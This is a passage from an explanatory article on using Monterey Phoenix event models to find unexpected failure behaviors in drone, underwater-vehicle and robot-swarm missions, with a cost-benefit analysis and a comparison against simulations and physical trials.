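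| Link to ground station lost | Try to reconnect for two minutes | Resume the search | Land |
| Link to camera or other payload lost | Reboot its controller | Resume the search | Return to launch, or land if the ground link is also down |
| Low fuel | Check the fuel level | Return to launch if there is enough | Land |

All seven use the same reusable pattern, in which an activity fails and the failure leads to a failsafe behavior. In MP, a failure is just another option at the point where it could happen. A simplified version of the low-fuel model looks like this:

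```
Search:  (* (  Detect ( Track | Resume )
             | Low_fuel Check_fuel ( Return | Land )  ) *);
```

Pilots use the term *bingo fuel* for the point at which an aircraft has just enough fuel to reach its landing place. Revill counted this as a failure only when it came unexpectedly early, such as 20 minutes into a 60-minute flight. The obvious response is to go home. But in some traces the drone left just after finding a possible target. It was doing what Revill had designed it to do, and the traces made him reconsider whether saving the drone should come first when someone is lost at sea. He modeled two other responses:

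- **Sacrifice the drone.** It looks around again before leaving. If it finds someone, it keeps tracking them until the fuel runs out.
- **Relieve the drone.** It asks the nearest drone to take over, and goes home or lands once the replacement arrives.

Both ideas need more work. In Revill's text, the operator decides whether to sacrifice a drone, but in his code the drone tracks any target it finds and the operator assesses the target only afterward. Also, a drone with just enough fuel to get home can't wait for a replacement. Revill notes that the low-fuel calculation would have to include the distance to the nearest drone, which changes constantly. His model also doesn't specify which drone should be the replacement.

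Giammarco also describes the reverse order, in which the drone reaches its low-fuel point and then finds and tracks a new target. She gives three possible requirements. The drone could send the target's last known location to the operator and keep flying home, ask permission to track the target, or track only targets it found before reaching that point. Sending the location seems a sensible default because rescuers learn where to look and don't lose the drone, although a person in the water may drift from that location.

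Revill's published code allows both orders, because the low-fuel option sits inside the search loop. It also allows a drone to land and then detect an object, since nothing ends the loop after a landing. Moving the low-fuel option after the loop would fix this, but it would also remove any trace in which a drone spots someone on its way home, so the modeler would have to add that possibility to the return flight.

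### Why one model could not hold every failure

Revill also put all seven failures into one model and found the results extremely difficult to inspect. In the low-fuel model, each pass through the search loop has four possible outcomes, so one drone has 21 possible searches at scope 2 and 85 at scope 3. With all seven failures as alternatives, each pass has 21 outcomes, and the totals rise to 463 and 9,724. Scope 2 also allows a second drone, and the two drones' searches can combine in more than 100,000 ways, not counting the operator's choices.

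He concluded that MP works better with one failure at a time. This keeps the traces readable but cannot show two failures together. A drone that is low on fuel may also have lost its ground link, and then it can't ask the operator for permission to stay. Modeling the failures two at a time would be a compromise, with 21 pairs to cover.

Comparing the separate models showed that the modeled drone cleared its old waypoints before returning to launch if it had left its permitted area, but not if its payload had failed. Revill replaced the two return procedures with one shared routine.

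The code printed in his appendix also contains mistakes. In the GPS model, the sign that separates alternatives is missing between failing to reconnect and succeeding, so a drone can make a controlled crash, then reconnect and fly home. The same sign is missing in the combined model, so a control surface fails after every detected object. These may be copying errors, but anyone who reuses the code should correct them first.

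### Two underwater vehicles and one undetected object

The problem Philips found cannot occur with only one vehicle. In his scenario, a foreign survey ship has been seen near an undersea data cable, and a US Navy ship launches two UUVs to search the area. Each vehicle surveys its own part, and then they meet to exchange information. After that, they take a closer look at anything suspicious and travel to a second ship for recovery. The ships are fictional, but Philips describes the problem as a hidden issue in an operational system.

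The model had 4,617 outcomes after pruning. Philips removed outcomes that broke the mission's logic, fell outside its context or would have distracted from the analysis. His slides don't give the number before pruning, or how many of the 4,617 end with the loss of both vehicles. In the outcome he examined:

1. One vehicle hits an object that it failed to detect, and stops working.
2. The other vehicle finishes its own survey and goes to the meeting point.
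3. It hears nothing from its partner and assumes that the partner's survey is incomplete.
4. It repeats that survey and hits the same object.

The slides swap the vehicles' labels. UUV 2 hits the object first on two slides and UUV 1 does on two others, but the sequence is the same.

The second collision follows from a requirement. The recently added meeting point raised the question of whether a vehicle that never hears from its partner should give priority to completing the survey or to identifying the targets already found. The program chose to complete the survey. That makes sense if the partner has only lost communications, but it is dangerous if something in the area has disabled the partner, and the surviving vehicle can't tell which has happened. Philips suggests offsetting the second vehicle's track to make another collision less likely.

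He argues that engineers would not have found the issue if they had modeled only one vehicle. That is convincing, since a lone vehicle has no partner to lose. But an experienced operator might have noticed the problem when reviewing the new requirement.

### Was the modeling worth the money?

Philips gives cost figures partly because such evidence is rare. He cites a review of 847 papers on model-based systems engineering, of which 360 mentioned its potential and only two reported a measured result.

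His own work cost $36,000, of which $30,000 went to four weeks of building and checking the reusable models and $6,000 to a week of analysis by a modeler and a subject expert. He weighs this cost against a 0.7 percent chance of a catastrophic collision when two vehicles run a 24-hour search, a 50 percent chance that the second vehicle passes close enough to hit the same object, and a replacement cost of $1.5 million.

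Changing the requirement does not prevent the first collision, so only avoiding the second counts as a saving. On the simplest reading, the chance of a second collision is 0.007 × 0.5, or 0.35 percent per mission. Multiplying this by $1.5 million gives an average loss of $5,250 per mission, so the work pays for itself after seven missions.

The slides don't define whether the 0.7 percent applies to the whole mission or to each vehicle, or whether $1.5 million replaces one vehicle or both. The answer depends on these definitions:

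| 0.7 percent applies to | $1.5 million replaces | Average saving per mission | Missions needed to recover $36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | One vehicle | $5,250 | 7 |
| The mission | Both vehicles | $2,625 | 14 |
| Each vehicle | One vehicle | About $10,400 | 4 |
| Each vehicle | Both vehicles | About $5,200 | 7 |

These figures assume that the change prevents every second collision and costs nothing. In practice, offsetting the track would only reduce the risk, and someone would have to pay for new software and testing. The slides also omit the source of the two percentages and the number of planned missions. If the Navy runs such searches regularly, the $36,000 still seems well spent on this problem. This one case is weaker evidence of the average return on modeling, which would have to include projects that spent a similar amount and found nothing.

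*A Systems Engineering Approach to Program Risk Management* (2024), published in a Defense Acquisition University journal, makes a broader case for modeling a design early. Its author simulated a critical UUV software update under four scenarios with different amounts of rework, and found a significant reduction in time and cost. These savings are simulated, so they depend on the assumptions about rework. *Model-based conceptual design with Monterey Phoenix* (2025), published in a defense simulation journal, addresses how the Navy can field UUVs quickly while budgets shrink.

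### Findings from other vehicle projects

Many of the surprises in other projects were faults in the model. Steward (2015), in *Functional Flow and Event-Driven Methods for Predicting System Performance*, studied a sea rescue that could use a helicopter, a drone, a UUV or an unmanned boat. Giammarco supplied the first MP model, which produced eight traces. In some, the local commander returned to base without recalling the searchers, and in others nobody sent a situation report. Steward corrected these faults, which left six traces.

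She later added a second searcher, which raised the total to 24 traces at scope 1. In all of them, both searchers found the same kind of object and did the same thing next. She noticed that the model tied the two searchers together too closely because she had expected traces in which one found the missing person while the other kept searching. At scope 2, the connection to the public server timed out before it returned any results.

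Giles (2018), in *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, modeled a battle between two drone swarms and found unwanted behavior in 152 of 162 traces. In those traces, the friendly swarm left before destroying every enemy drone. All 152 came from one mistake, a rule that made the swarm leave after a single hit. Giles changed the rule to require as many hits as there were enemy drones.

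In two of the eight traces from another version of the battle, the swarm started tracking a target after low power should have sent it home. Giles noted that this could be acceptable if the swarm was defending something more valuable than itself. Where the swarm's survival mattered more, a constraint removed both traces. She left equipment failures and failsafe behaviors out of her models, so her results don't show how a swarm would cope with the failures Revill studied.

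Adding detail to a model can make it take much longer to run. Giles's model of a mission to intercept ships produced 11 traces at scope 2 in about a quarter of a second when it included only broad tactics, such as "search" and "evade". Adding the specific maneuvers within each tactic increased the number of traces to 3,072 and the run time to 104 minutes.

A 2018 project for Naval Air Systems Command started from one scenario, in which a drone called Skyzer finds a vessel and delivers a payload to it. Giammarco reported other traces in which the payload missed, the drone had to turn back before finding the vessel, or the drone dropped the payload without finding the vessel. The modeler had not intended the last trace, but it suggested that a drone that has to turn back could drop the payload at its maximum range, if the vessel had some way to retrieve it.

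Giammarco also lists a 2017 finding by Reese, who examined work by Beaufait, Constable and Jent on a drone in a disaster relief mission. The drone reports that its status is acceptable, and the operator then aborts the mission for no apparent reason. This could result from a missing constraint or be a realistic human error. The operator might also have a good reason that the model leaves out, such as a change in the weather.

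For a 2022 study, Giammarco used models of Aquaticus, a competition between teams of people and robots. Two traces from the loosely constrained model contained three unexpected violations of the game's rules. After corrections, the final model had eight valid traces. Giammarco gave each a risk score and calculated the total, maximum and average. The total depends partly on how finely the modeler divides the events. Splitting "robot fails" into "motor fails" and "battery fails" adds traces and can raise the total without making the game riskier.

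### What event models leave out

MP represents a vehicle's motion, sensors and software only as events that a modeler has written down, and does not simulate them. Under Revill's GPS failsafe, for example, the drone should crash deliberately if it can't reconnect within 20 seconds, but in the model, "less than 20 seconds" and "more than 20 seconds" are only two options. The model has no clock or map, so it doesn't show that the real drone, at its cruising speed of 18 meters per second, would travel 360 meters in 20 seconds, possibly toward people.

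Steward ran into the same limit when comparing vehicles. The MP prototype she used had no way to enter speeds or other vehicle characteristics, so she simulated rescue times in a different tool, Innoslate. Near shore, the drone averaged 1 hour 49 minutes and the helicopter 2 hours 18 minutes, but the drone could not pick anyone up, so it could only assist. Current versions of MP accept durations, but someone still has to measure or estimate them.

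The modeler also has to supply sensor errors. Philips could include the event "fails to detect the object", but how often that happens depends on the sensor, the seabed and the vehicle's path. His 50 percent chance of a repeat collision depends on the distance between two tracks, which event traces don't contain.

The limit matters most for learned controllers, such as a neural network that picks out people in camera images. A modeler can write `( Recognize | Miss )` and see what follows from a miss, which is useful because the consequences may be the same whatever caused the miss. But MP cannot show which images the network will get wrong, and other mistakes, such as reporting a wave as a person, appear only if the modeler adds them.

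### Adding simulations and real robots

Methods other than MP can fill some of these gaps. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined a formal model with simulations and physical trials to study five robots moving racks in a small public cloakroom. The robots were not supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed in the amber zone around it.

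The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a more realistic one that included friction, collisions and noise. They put the data from both into a model checker, which found that robots could enter the red zone. Five trials with real robots, tracked by overhead cameras, confirmed the violation. But the real robots spent much longer in the wrong places than the realistic simulation predicted:

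| Situation | Realistic simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

Each figure is an average per 200-second trial. The exact differences are uncertain because there were so few trials and the robots move partly at random. The simulations correctly predicted that the robots would break the rule, but they predicted poorly how long the exit would be obstructed. The model checker used simulation data, so its agreement with the simulations is weak confirmation. The physical trials were a more independent test, and neither Revill nor Philips reports a comparable one.
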